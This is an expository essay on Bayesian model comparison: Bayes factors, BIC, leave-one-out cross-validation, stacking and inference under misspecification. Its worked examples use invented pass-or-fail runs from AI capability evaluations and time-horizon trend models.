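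Lindley's paradox is the conflict between a significant p-value and a Bayes factor that favors the simpler model. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives an example from a city that recorded 49,581 newborn boys and 48,870 girls. The p-value for the hypothesis that boys and girls are equally likely is 0.023. But if the alternative model has a flat prior on the probability of a boy, and the prior odds are even, the equal-chances model has a posterior probability of 0.95. This happens because the flat prior spreads the alternative's predictions over every possible ratio, including 90% boys.

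Defenders of Bayes factors reply that the result should count against the alternative, because it made absurd predictions. A more sensible prior would confine the probability of a boy to between 48% and 52%. This range is 25 times narrower than the original, so the alternative's marginal likelihood is 25 times higher, and a Bayes factor of 19 in favor of equal chances becomes a factor of 1.3 against them. On this view, the analyst should use real information to set the prior. Kass and Raftery describe a study of one strain of bacteria in which data on 12 other strains could supply that information. An evaluator could similarly use the success curves of earlier AI systems to set a prior for the slope of the next system's curve.

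Often there is no information to guide the choice of prior, or experts disagree about it. The analyst can then repeat the calculation under many priors. Kass and Raftery report an experiment in which 20 people each wrote 50 database queries. The researchers compared two models for predicting errors, one based on the number of conditions in a query and the other on measures of its complexity. The Bayes factor in favor of the complexity model was about 8 by a quick approximation and 10.8 by a more accurate one. The researchers then tried roughly ten million combinations of priors. After they discarded the unreasonable ones, the lowest factor was 3.0, and they concluded that there was some, but not strong, evidence for complexity. Reporting the result this way is more honest than giving a single number, though it still depends on which priors the researchers considered unreasonable.

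In their rejoinder to Morey and colleagues, Gelman and Shalizi accept that they give up a chance to refute the model when they refuse to take a prior seriously, but they still maintain that Bayes factors depend so heavily on arbitrary features of a model that they are useless. That seems too strong for the 12 tasks, where the Bayes factor was 90 billion, but about right for detecting a slight bend in a trend with only a dozen points.

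The marginal likelihood is also hard to calculate accurately, because it is usually an integral over many parameters that software can only approximate. Modrák and colleagues test such software by simulation. They choose one of two models at random, draw parameters from its prior, simulate a dataset and have the software calculate each model's posterior probability. Over many repetitions, models given a probability of 80% should be the source of the data 80% of the time. Software that ignored the data and always returned the prior probabilities would pass this test, so they add a second test that also checks the parameters and can catch this error. They recommend running at least several hundred simulations. Two widely used packages, bridgesampling and BayesFactor, passed every available check on the models they tried. These tests can show that a Bayes factor is correct for the priors the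 analyst chose, but not that those priors were sensible.

### BIC, the usual substitute

Studies of AI capabilities report the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, far more often than a Bayes factor. It requires no explicit prior and no difficult integral:

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Here L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameters, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. Lower values are better. If ΔBIC is the BIC of model 0 minus that of model 1, then

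Bayes factor for model 1 ≈ exp(ΔBIC/2)

Differences of 2, 6 and 10 therefore correspond to factors of about 3, 20 and 150, the boundaries on Kass and Raftery's scale.

The approximation works because, with plenty of data, the likelihood forms a narrow peak around the best-fitting parameters. The marginal likelihood is roughly the height of this peak multiplied by the share of the prior beneath it. The peak's width in each direction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with k parameters the share shrinks in proportion to n^(−k/2). Taking logarithms and multiplying by −2 gives BIC, plus a remainder that contains the prior. BIC drops the remainder, so its estimate of the Bayes factor can stay wrong by a constant multiple however large the sample. In the simplest cases, dropping the remainder amounts to using a prior with about as much information as one observation, rather than one chosen for the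 problem.

For the eight runs at one task, BIC approximates the exact Bayes factor well when the number of passes is in the middle of the range. With four passes it gives a factor of 2.8 in favor of the fixed model, against an exact value of 2.5, and with six passes both are about one. With eight passes it gives 91 in favor of the flexible model, against an exact value of 28. The approximation is poor there because the best-fitting probability is exactly one, at the edge of the possible range, where the likelihood has no symmetrical peak. This case is common in capability data, which contain many tasks that a system always passes or always fails.

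The choice of n causes more trouble. Kass and Raftery advise counting individual trials in pass-or-fail data, but warn that the right count can be subtle when a model has several levels, such as runs within tasks. In the 12-task comparison, the factor for separate probabilities is about 230 million if n is the 96 runs and about 21 trillion if n is the 12 tasks. The exact value is 90 billion. All three values overwhelmingly favour separate probabilities, but when the evidence is more evenly balanced, the choice of n could change which model is favoured.

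Small samples are also a problem, particularly for trend models. Kass and Raftery were uneasy about the underlying approximation with fewer than five observations per parameter and comfortable with more than 20. A straight-line trend has three parameters (slope, intercept and the size of the noise), so METR's original 12 frontier systems give only four observations per parameter.

BIC also depends on the likelihood being correct. Suppose two success curves have the same number of parameters, and one run at each task would give a factor of 3 between them. If a system's eight runs at each task always agree, the last seven add no information, but a likelihood that treats all eight as independent raises the factor to 3⁸, or about 6,600. An exact Bayes factor has much the same fault because it uses the same likelihood.

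## The case for scoring predictions on held-out data

A Bayes factor relies on each candidate model's likelihood even when the analyst knows that the likelihood is wrong. When no candidate is true (the "M-open" case), Aki Vehtari, Yuling Yao, Andrew Gelman and other statisticians instead ask which one best predicts new data. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) argue in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* that real problems are almost always M-open. Their method assumes that future data will resemble the data already collected, but not that any candidate is true.

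### Two ways to score a forecast

The analyst fits each model to part of the data and scores its forecasts for the rest. If a model gives a run a probability p of passing, the two usual scores are

log score = log p for a pass, log(1 − p) for a fail

Brier score = (1 − p)² for a pass, p² for a fail

Higher log scores and lower Brier scores indicate better predictions. Suppose an AI system attempts 100 short tasks once each and passes 95. One statistical model predicted a 90% chance of success on every task, and another predicted 99%.

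| | 90% forecast | 99% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Log score for a pass | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Log score for a fail | −2.30 | −4.61 |
| Total log score, 100 runs | −21.5 | −24.0 |
| Brier score for a pass | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score for a fail | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Mean Brier score, 100 runs | 0.0500 | 0.0491 |

The 90% forecast does better on the log score, and the 99% forecast does slightly better on the Brier score. Both scores are proper, so a forecaster gets the best average result by stating the true probability, and a 95% forecast would have beaten both models on either score. The scores differ in how heavily they penalise a confident mistake. The log score's penalty has no upper limit, while the Brier score's never exceeds one. If a success curve gives a system one chance in 8,600 of failing a five-second question, a single failure lowers the log score by nine units. An evaluator who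 suspects that a few slips on easy tasks are deciding a comparison can check the result against the Brier score.

### Leaving out one observation at a time

A model usually scores better on the data used to fit it than on new data. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, therefore aim to estimate the expected log predictive density, or ELPD. This is the total log score that the fitted model would get, on average, on a new dataset of the same size. Nobody knows the process that would generate the new dataset, so the analyst reuses the old one. He or she removes one observation, fits the model to the others, records the log of the probability it gives to the missing observation, and repeats this for every observation:

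ELPD-LOO = Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

Here y₋ᵢ is all the data except observation i, and LOO stands for "leave one out".

In the 12-task example, the runs were unanimous on eight tasks and evenly split on the other four. If the analyst removes one pass, 47 passes in 95 runs remain, and the model with a single pass probability and a flat prior gives the missing pass a probability of 48/97. The model with a separate probability for each task gives 8/9 to a missing run on a unanimous task and 4/9 on a mixed one. The log probabilities of all 96 runs, each left out in turn, sum to −67.5 for the single probability and −33.5 for separate probabilities, a difference of 34.

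The standard error of this difference is √n times the standard deviation of the per-run differences in log score, which here is √96 × 0.33, or about 3.2. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues liken this calculation to a paired test and recommend plotting the individual differences. In this example the plot would show that the whole advantage comes from the eight unanimous tasks, and that separate probabilities do slightly worse on the mixed ones.

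A common rule of thumb, applied in *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for experimental psychology*, is to take a difference seriously if it exceeds both 4 and twice its standard error. But the standard error of 3.2 is calculated as if the 96 runs were independent. Adding up the differences within each task first raises it to about 9.5. The advantage of 34 still meets the rule, but a smaller one might not. Vehtari (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, lists three situations that can make the standard error unreliable: the models make very similar predictions, they are misspecified, or there is little data. A comparison of two trend models fitted to a dozen AI systems can easily involve all three.

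Refitting a model thousands of times is slow, so Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry developed a shortcut. The analyst fits the model once to all the data, draws parameter settings from the posterior, and weights each draw by one over the probability it gives to the held-out observation. Settings that give that observation a high probability then count for less, which approximates fitting the model without it. Sometimes a few draws get nearly all the weight, so the method smooths the largest weights and flags observations for which the analyst should refit the model.

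### Which data to leave out

The difference of 34 measures how well the models predict another run at a task the system has already attempted seven times, but forecasters usually care about tasks it has never attempted. When the analyst removes all eight runs at a task, the model with separate probabilities has no information about that task and gives each run a 50% chance of passing. Scored run by run, its advantage falls from 34 to 6. Even the 6 is an artefact, because removing a task with eight passes makes the other model's predicted chance of a pass on that task slightly too low, and removing one with eight fails makes it slightly too high.

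Psychologists face the same choice when they test several people many times each. *Probabilistic Inference* fitted its models to 15 people and predicted the sixteenth, because the goal was to predict the behaviour of additional people. This method could score a model that drew everyone's parameters from a shared distribution, but not one that gave each person unrelated parameters, since that model made no prediction about anyone new. For an evaluator, the equivalent of the shared-distribution model is one in which task difficulties vary around the value predicted from task length.

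For capability data, the analyst should usually go further and remove whole families of tasks. A system's results on one task may reveal a lot about its results on a closely related one. If the related task stays in the fitting data, the held-out score will overstate how well the statistical model predicts results on unfamiliar work. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues warn that cross-validation fails if the observations depend on each other in ways the model leaves out, or if the current data don't represent future data. Removing whole families helps with the first problem, but it can't show how well a success curve would predict results on tasks longer than any in the suite.

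Trend models need a split by date. If the analyst removes a system released in 2024 but keeps those from 2023 and 2025, the model only has to fill a gap. A fairer test is to fit the trend to systems released before some date and score its forecasts for later ones. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026), which also uses held-out predictions to check calibration, relates this to a long tradition of sequential checking in fields such as climatology and economics.

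How far ahead the scored forecasts extend also matters. The two trends described earlier that start with a 200-day doubling, one steady and one accelerating, agree exactly on the date of the next doubling but differ by almost 700 days on the tenth. Scores for forecasts one doubling ahead would barely help an analyst choose between them for a long-range forecast. However, testing forecasts two years ahead requires results from two years after the fitting data end, and the short history of time horizons allows few such tests.

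### Bayes factors as forecasting scores

The marginal likelihood is itself a record of forecasts. Its logarithm is

log Pr(y) = log Pr(y₁) + log Pr(y₂ | y₁) + … + log Pr(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term is the log score of the prediction for one observation, given only the observations before it. The first prediction is based on the prior alone.

In the earlier example of a system that passes all eight runs at one task, the flexible model's successive forecasts multiply to 1/9. Leave-one-out scoring bases each forecast on the other seven passes, so every forecast is 8/9 and the product is 0.39. The fixed model's score is the same under both methods, so the ratio in favour of the flexible model rises from the Bayes factor of 28 to about 100. The difference comes entirely from the early successive forecasts, which are based on fewer passes.

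Fong and Holmes (2019) proved a more general connection in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*. The log marginal likelihood equals the sum of the average log scores per held-out observation when leaving out one observation, then two, and so on up to all n. A tenth of these averages come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the data.

A vague prior can decide a Bayes factor. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 points around a sloping line and compared a straight-line model with a constant one. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope, the Bayes factor was about 13 to one in favour of the line. With a variance of 10,000, it was about seven to one in favour of the constant. When Fong and Holmes used 10% of the data for training before they began scoring, the line scored better under both priors, by nearly the same margin.

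Gronau and Wagenmakers, two psychologists who favour Bayes factors, reply in *Rejoinder* (2019) that sensitivity to the prior can be desirable because a prior can express a theory. They also object that leave-one-out scoring uses later observations to predict earlier ones. That objection is right for trend models, but predicting each observation only from earlier ones avoids this problem.

### Combining models instead of choosing one

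An analyst can also use held-out scores to combine forecasts. Suppose one model gives an AI system a 90% chance of passing each task, another gives it 20%, and the system passes 60 of 100 tasks. With even prior odds, the 90% model has a posterior probability of 0.999. Weighting the forecasts by posterior probability therefore gives a combined forecast of about 90%, far above the observed pass rate of 60%.

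Stacking instead uses the weights that give the best held-out score for the combined forecast. The analyst chooses weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none negative and adding up to one, to maximise

Σᵢ log(Σₖ wₖ Pr(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ))

In this example, the stacking weights are 4/7 for the 90% model and 3/7 for the 20% model, and the combined forecast is 60%. If the system kept passing 60% of tasks, more data would move the 90% model's posterior probability even closer to one but leave the stacking weights unchanged.

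Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, tested stacking on data from a normal distribution centred on 3.4. Their eight candidates were normal distributions centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data accumulated, the posterior probability went to the candidate centred on 3, while stacking kept a mixture that predicted new data better in all but very small samples. Adding copies of the candidate centred on 4 worsened the forecasts from posterior weighting but didn't affect stacking. Stacking would therefore help an analyst whose candidates include several nearly identical trend curves. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, apply a similar idea to the parameter settings of a single misspecified model, keeping a mixture of settings when no single one predicts all the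 data well.

Stacking weights can be badly misleading as evidence for a model, as Gronau and Wagenmakers show with ten successes in 20 trials. They compare three models that restrict the success rate to below 25%, between 25% and 75%, and above 75%. The middle model has a posterior probability of 0.99 but a stacking weight of zero. The other two get half the weight each because their opposite errors cancel out, so their average forecasts slightly better. Stacking is also unstable in small samples. Yao and colleagues found that leave-one-out estimates were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter, and METR's original trend line has fewer than that.

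### A comparison that may never settle

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, raised a more basic objection to leave-one-out scoring. Suppose an AI system's true chance of passing is exactly one half and it passes exactly half its runs. An analyst compares a model that fixes the chance at one half with a flexible model that puts a flat prior on it. As the number of runs grows from 100 to 10,000, the Bayes factor for the fixed model rises from about 8 to about 80, but the leave-one-out ratio stays at about 2.7. That ratio corresponds to a model weight of 0.731, which more data will not raise.

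This happens because the flexible model is fitted to all the other runs, which puts its estimate of the chance close to one half. Its disadvantage on each run shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but there are n runs, so the total approaches one unit of log score. Under some priors, adding data that fit the simple model perfectly even reduces the simple model's weight.

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues accept the mathematics but consider the problem unimportant, because the two models make almost the same forecasts by the time the ratio levels off. They would usually keep the flexible model, provided it passes its checks, because it is less likely to understate the uncertainty. They also object to turning scores into weights without considering the scores' standard errors, and recommend stacking if the analyst needs weights. In the always-passes version of the example, stacking gives the simple model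 a weight of one however few runs there are. Gronau and Wagenmakers are suspicious of that too, and ask whether seeing two white swans is enough to establish that all swans are white.

For forecasting, Vehtari and colleagues have the better argument, since an evaluator loses little by using a flexible model that, once fitted, makes nearly the same predictions as the simple one. But some questions about AI progress are about the simple model itself, such as whether the doubling time has stayed constant. An evaluator asking this may want evidence for constancy that grows as the data accumulate, which a Bayes factor with a defensible prior can provide but leave-one-out scores can't.

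Neither method shows that the winning model is good enough to use. Suppose the best candidate has an average held-out log score of −0.60 per run. If every run had a 71% chance of passing, no forecaster could do better on average. If the results depended entirely on some feature of the tasks that all the candidates leave out, a model that included it could score close to zero. The differences between the candidates' scores could be the same in both cases. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues therefore require strict checks of a model before using it for prediction, and *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) pairs stacking with posterior predictive checks. Gronau and Wagenmakers also accept that even the best model in a set may describe the data poorly. In that case, they would refine the models or develop new theories and compare them on new data.

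## What a ranking says when every candidate is wrong

A model can have a Bayes factor of more than 10^21 over each of its rivals and still be unable to reproduce the data. This happens in a slightly larger version of the 12-task example.

An AI system makes eight runs at each of 20 tasks, all of which take a human about two hours. It passes every run on eight of the tasks, fails every run on another eight, and passes four of the eight runs on each of the remaining four. In total, it passes 80 of 160 runs. The numbers are invented, but METR's real data contain a similar pattern. An analyst starts with three candidate models:

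- Model A gives every task the same unknown pass probability, with a flat prior.
- Model B fixes that probability at exactly one half, as a success curve does for tasks as long as the system's time horizon.
- Model C gives each task its own unknown pass probability, each with a flat prior.

### An overwhelming winner

Under B, any particular sequence of 160 passes and fails has probability 2⁻¹⁶⁰, or 6.84 × 10⁻⁴⁹. For A, the analyst averages p⁸⁰(1 − p)⁸⁰ over the flat prior and gets 80! × 80! ÷ 161!, or 6.75 × 10⁻⁵⁰. For C, the analyst takes a separate average for each task. A task with k passes contributes k!(8 − k)! ÷ 9!, which is 1/9 if the runs are unanimous and 1/630 if they split evenly. The marginal likelihood of C is therefore

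(1/9)¹⁶ × (1/630)⁴ = 3.43 × 10⁻²⁷

The Bayes factor favors B over A by 10 to one, because the system passed exactly half its runs and A also gives probability to other pass rates. It favors C over B by 5 × 10²¹ to one. C gives each unanimous result a probability of 1/9, while B gives it 1/256, so C's likelihood is 28 times B's on each of 16 tasks. B's likelihood is only 2.5 times C's on each of the other four. If the three models start with equal probabilities, C's posterior probability is about 2 × 10⁻²² short of one.

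The analyst then runs a posterior predictive check on C, using the number of unanimous tasks as the discrepancy statistic. The observed number is 16, while the expected number under both A and B is about 0.2, so A and B fail. The analyst can check C in two ways, depending on what is held fixed.

If the analyst simulates 20 new tasks from C, an average of only 4.4 will be unanimous, and the probability of 16 or more is 7 × 10⁻⁸. C's flat prior makes all nine possible pass counts equally probable, so two ninths of new tasks should be unanimous. The 160 runs don't change this fraction, because the tasks' pass probabilities are independent in C.

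If the analyst instead simulates reruns of the same 20 tasks, C does better but still fails. The expected number of unanimous tasks under C is 8.6, and the probability of 16 or more is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. For a task with eight passes, the posterior pass probability under the flat prior averages about 0.9, and the chance of another eight passes in a row is only 53%.

This failure would matter to an evaluator who wanted to know how often the system can solve a new task at least once in eight attempts. C predicts 89% of tasks, but in the data the system solved only 12 of the 20, or 60%.

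### A fourth model

Model C lets tasks differ, but the check suggests that it is wrong to assume pass probabilities near one half are as common as those near zero or one. Model D also gives each task its own pass probability, but draws it from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.1. This distribution is U-shaped, and about 64% of the probabilities drawn from it are below 1% or above 99%.

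| Model | Marginal likelihood | Expected unanimous tasks among 20 new ones | Probability of 16 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.75 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.2 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| B | 6.84 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 0.2 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| C | 3.43 × 10⁻²⁷ | 4.4 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| D | 3.13 × 10⁻²¹ | 15.7 | 0.57 |

D beats C by about 9 × 10⁵ to one. It also predicts that the system will pass at least once on 61% of new tasks, close to the observed 60%.

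A proponent of Bayes factors can fairly say that nothing went wrong, because adding D to the list does not change the odds of C against B. The Bayes factor also measured how much better D is than C, which the posterior predictive check alone could not do.

A proponent of predictive checks would reply that the analyst had no reason to look for D until C failed. Nothing in the marginal likelihoods of A, B and C indicated a problem, and an analyst who relied on them alone would have published the 89% forecast.

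Held-out scores give the same ranking as the Bayes factors. When the analyst leaves out one run at a time, the total log scores are −111.9 for A, −110.9 for B, −41.0 for C and −28.8 for D. When the analyst leaves out whole tasks and scores each task's eight results together, D leads C by 13.7, which is exactly the log Bayes factor. These must match because neither C nor D uses one task's results to predict another's. C is far ahead of B on both held-out scores and Bayes factors, but neither method shows that C is inadequate.

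D has a weakness of its own, which is that the analyst invented it after seeing 16 unanimous tasks. This matters less for the Bayes factor than one might expect. Suppose the analyst had listed ten possible values for the beta parameter in advance, including 0.1, and given them equal weight. The combined model would still beat C by at least 90,000 to one, because averaging over ten values can reduce the marginal likelihood by at most a factor of ten. But D's success on the check is nearly worthless as a test, since the analyst designed D to pass it. (This is one case of a general problem with using the same data twice.)

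D can also fail a different check. Under D, fewer than one task in 20 should split exactly four to four. Four did, and the probability of four or more is about 0.0008. This may reflect only how neat the invented data are, or real tasks may fall into more distinct groups than a beta distribution allows. Fresh tasks would help to settle both questions. With 20 new tasks, the probability of between 12 and 19 unanimous results is 0.98 under D, while the probability of 12 or more is about 0.0003 under C.

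### Where the posterior probability goes

The analyst in this example found a better model. In an M-open problem there is always a better model than any on the list, and the theory of misspecification describes what a ranking does in the meantime. It depends on a measure of distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the real process gives result x the probability g(x) and a model gives it f(x), the divergence is

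KL(g, f) = Σₓ g(x) log[g(x) ÷ f(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to a model is the average log score that a forecaster loses by using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. If an AI system's true pass rate is 0.5, a statistical model that puts it at 0.4 has a divergence of 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.6), or about 0.020 per run.

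With many independent observations, the log Bayes factor for model 1 over model 2 is roughly

log BF₁₂ ≈ n × (KL₂ − KL₁)

Here KL₁ and KL₂ are the smallest divergences the two models can achieve with any parameter settings. The model with the smaller divergence eventually gets all the posterior probability, even if both models are wrong. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) credits this result to a 1966 paper by Robert Berk. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version for models with infinitely many parameters.

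C's win showed so little about C because the formula depends only on the difference between the two divergences. C could have won by the same margin even if both models had been much further from the truth.

With enough data, Bayes factors and held-out log scores both find the candidate that loses the least log score. An evaluator who must pick one model from the list to forecast similar runs could reasonably want that candidate, but identifying it may take a lot of data.

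### Two models that are equally wrong

If two candidates are equally far from the truth, the formula gives an average log Bayes factor of zero. Each new observation moves the log Bayes factor up or down, like a step in a random walk, so its typical distance from zero after n observations is proportional to √n. With enough data, it is nearly always far from zero on one side or the other.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, illustrate this with a fair coin. One model puts the probability of heads at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. If they start with equal probabilities and the coin lands heads x times in n tosses, the odds for the 0.4 model are

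(0.4 ÷ 0.6)^(2x − n)

An excess of 12 heads over tails, or of 12 tails over heads, gives one model a posterior probability above 99%. An excess at least this large occurs in about 73% of datasets of a thousand tosses and in more than 99% of datasets of a million. Each model is favored half the time. An ideal summary of the evidence would be a tie between the models, but a tie becomes less likely with more data.

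A predictive check would reject both models in almost every dataset, because about 500 heads in a thousand tosses is more than six standard deviations from either model's expected count. Stacking would also do well, because equal weights on 0.4 and 0.6 produce a forecast of 0.5, the true probability of heads.

The problem gets worse if the observations depend on each other. Suppose an evaluator compares the same two pass rates on 160 runs. If the runs are independent and the true rate is one half, one of the two rates gets more than 99% of the posterior probability in about 38% of datasets. If instead the 160 runs consist of eight at each of 20 tasks, and all eight runs at a task always agree, that share rises to 82%, even though the true rate is still one half. This happens because the eight runs at a task all move the log Bayes factor in the same direction.

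Exact ties are rare, so Yang and Zhu also compared a model with a probability of heads of 0.42 against the 0.6 model. The 0.42 model is closer to the truth and will eventually win, but they found that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". After a thousand tosses, the worse model has a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The log Bayes factor in favour of the better model averages only about 7.4 at that point, with a standard deviation of about 11.5. Such mistakes occur in more than 1% of datasets until there are over 11,600 tosses.

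This behaviour can occur only if the models make different predictions even at their best settings and err in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared 0.4 with 0.42, both too low, the better value, 0.42, dominated. If two models converge on the same predictions, their posterior probabilities can still vary at random between datasets, but this does less harm because both models give the same forecast.

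Yang and Zhu's real concern was evolutionary trees. Biologists use Bayesian methods to infer from DNA which species are most closely related. So many of their results have a posterior probability of 100% that they commonly report the figure only when it is lower, yet some of these 100% results contradict each other. To study the problem, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA in which some sites evolved faster than others and analysed it with a model that assumed one rate for all sites. With 10,000 sites, the true tree got a posterior probability below 1% in 25.0% of datasets, and a wrong tree got more than 99% in 16.6% of them.

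They find it unsatisfying to call this "user error" on the grounds that the analyst left the true model off the list, though they note that biologists already use posterior predictive checks to look for such problems. Their reason is that three decades of work have produced sophisticated models of evolution, and all of them are still wrong. The "user error" defence works for the coin, where an analyst can add a model with a probability of 0.5, but it works less well for AI capabilities, where nobody knows what the missing model is.

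### Two published cases of overconfidence

In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) looked for the same behaviour in two prominent studies. They couldn't collect new data, so they resampled the old data many times and recalculated the posterior probabilities each time. If the original result was reliable, most of the resampled datasets should have favoured the same model.

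One study compared nine versions of a model of the American economy that is the starting point for much of the forecasting at central banks. Eight versions fixed some of the parameters that the base version estimated. One of these, M3, had a posterior probability of 0.99 in the original analysis. Oelrich and colleagues created 1,000 resampled datasets, drawing blocks of consecutive observations to preserve the dependence over time. In 35% of these datasets, one version had a probability above 0.99, but five different versions reached that level across the datasets. Another version, M7, had a probability above 0.9 in many of them. The original researchers seem not to have believed their result, because they continued with the base version without comment.

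The other study used brain scans to find where the sound of speech enters a network of three brain regions. The original analysis gave one region a probability of 1.00 of being the entry point. Oelrich and colleagues removed a participant whose data duplicated another's and resampled the remaining 25 people 10,000 times. Most resampled datasets strongly favoured the original answer, but a noticeable share conclusively supported a different region, and few results fell in between.

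Resampling only approximates collecting new data, so these percentages are rough. Still, an evaluator could easily resample a capability benchmark in the same way, by whole tasks or families of tasks, to see whether the preferred success curve changes. This would take far more computation than the usual single calculation, but it would show whether a large Bayes factor depended on the particular tasks in the suite.

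Oelrich and colleagues also worked out why the Bayes factor varies so much, for the case of two linear regressions that assume the same known amount of noise. In simplified notation, the variance of the log Bayes factor across datasets is

variance = r × G + r² × U ÷ 2

G is the total squared gap between the two models' best predictions, divided by the noise variance they assume. U measures the flexibility that the models don't share, such as parameters that only one of them has. The ratio r is the real noise variance divided by the assumed variance. Overconfidence is therefore likely when the models make very different predictions, are flexible in different ways, or assume less noise than the data contain.

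The formula doesn't directly include how wrong the models are. But two models that are both close to the truth must also be close to each other, so badly misspecified models can differ more from each other.

For capability data, r is the most worrying term. A success curve that treats eight nearly identical runs as independent underestimates the variation between datasets, as does a regression with too little noise. The gap G is a serious problem if the candidate success curves predict very different results on the suite's tasks. It matters less for steady and accelerating trends in time horizons. These are hard to tell apart early on, so a Bayes factor between them is more likely to be weak than severely overconfident.

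The formula also supports Gelman's preference for building one large model that contains the candidates as special cases. In such a model, parameter settings close to each other make nearly the same predictions, so a small change in the data shifts the posterior only slightly. In a 2024 blog post about the paper, under the same title, Gelman writes that full Bayesian inference usually works well for continuous parameters, while stacking and similar methods seem to work much better for a few separate models. He calls the lack of a theory covering both cases an open problem, because an analyst can turn a list of models into a continuous family or divide a family into a list. Replying to a comment, he adds that he is "almost never interested" in the probability of a model given the data.

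Huggins and Miller propose a less drastic remedy, called BayesBag. The analyst resamples the data about 100 times, calculates the models' posterior probabilities each time, and averages them. When two models are equally wrong, the ordinary posterior probability of either one goes to zero or one with equal chance. The averaged probability instead converges to one half, provided the resampled datasets are suitably smaller than the original. For N observations, Huggins and Miller suggest a default size of N^0.95, or N^0.75 if there are plenty of data and serious misspecification is likely. For 228 tasks, these sizes are about 174 and 59. If one of the candidates is true, the method is slightly too cautious.

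BayesBag makes an evaluator less likely to declare one model better when neither is. It doesn't show whether the models are any good, since two bad models can also have a probability of one half each. It is also hard to apply to a trend over time, because the basic method treats the observations as independent.

Some comparisons remain useful even when every candidate model is wrong. *Additive Bayesian Variable Selection Under Censoring and Misspecification* (Rossell and Rubio, 2021) examines how to choose a model's variables, both for survival data and for a class of regressions that includes one for pass-or-fail outcomes. In these settings, Bayesian selection still eventually discards variables that don't improve the model's predictions, but it can become much worse at detecting variables that do. An evaluator could therefore put some trust in a Bayes factor that favours including, for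 example, the clarity of a task's instructions as a predictor of success, but should be more careful about concluding from a Bayes factor that clarity makes no difference.

### When the best candidate is on the list and loses

In every case so far, the closest model has eventually ranked first. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) describes a case in which the posterior moves away from the closest model as data accumulate, at least until the sample is very large.

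In the simplest version, the true relation between x and y is a flat line at zero. A fair coin decides whether each data point lies exactly at x = 0 and y = 0, or has a random x between −1 and 1 and a y that is normal noise around zero. The candidates are polynomials with up to 50 terms, from a flat line to very wiggly curves. All of them wrongly assume that the noise is the same everywhere. The flat line is still the best candidate by Kullback–Leibler divergence and by squared error, and it has a substantial prior probability.

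With 100 data points, about half of them at zero, the posterior favours complicated curves that predict badly, even though the points at zero lie exactly on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise the same everywhere, standard Bayesian inference worked very well. In related experiments with several predictors, standard inference recovered only at large sample sizes, and it needed more data with 100 candidate predictors than with 50.

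This happens because an average of candidates can forecast better than the best single candidate. In the coin example, the average of the two forecasts, 0.4 and 0.6, is better than either alone. In the regression, a Bayesian forecast averages over many curves. This average can be much more certain at x = 0 than elsewhere, which no single candidate can be, and so it gets a very good log score at the points there. Curves gain posterior weight by contributing to this score, so a collection of individually poor curves can receive high weight.

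This is an exception to the rule that the posterior settles on the closest candidate. Mathematicians can prove that rule only under extra conditions. The usual condition is that the prior puts some weight near the closest candidate, but *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where this isn't enough. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments suggest, but don't prove, that the posterior would stay wrong forever with an infinite list of candidates.

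They also found that the failure shows up in the forecast scores. After about 90 observations in one run, the averaged forecast had beaten the best single candidate by more than 30 units of log score. If the model and prior had been correct, a lead that large would have had a probability of less than e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. An analyst with real data couldn't do this exact calculation, because it requires knowing which candidate is best.

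Their repair makes the data count for less. The analyst raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. A value in between can help when the observations are less independent than the model assumes. For example, if a system's eight runs at each task always agree, setting η = 1/8 makes the eight runs count as one.

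Grünwald and van Ommen choose the rate, η, with an algorithm called SafeBayes. It tries a range of values and, for each one, predicts every observation from those before it. It scores the forecast from each parameter setting separately and then averages the scores, so poor settings worsen the score even when the averaged forecast is good. An ordinary log score would measure only the averaged forecast, and so would reward the behaviour that caused the trouble. In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and recovered a nearly flat line. When the model was correct, it performed about as well as standard Bayesian inference.

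Held-out scores don't reliably solve this problem. Grünwald and van Ommen report that they also had severe difficulties when they used BIC and several forms of cross-validation to choose among the candidates. Leave-one-out scoring with the log score failed to find a good learning rate. With squared error it worked, but only for predicting y, not for assessing how accurate those predictions would be.

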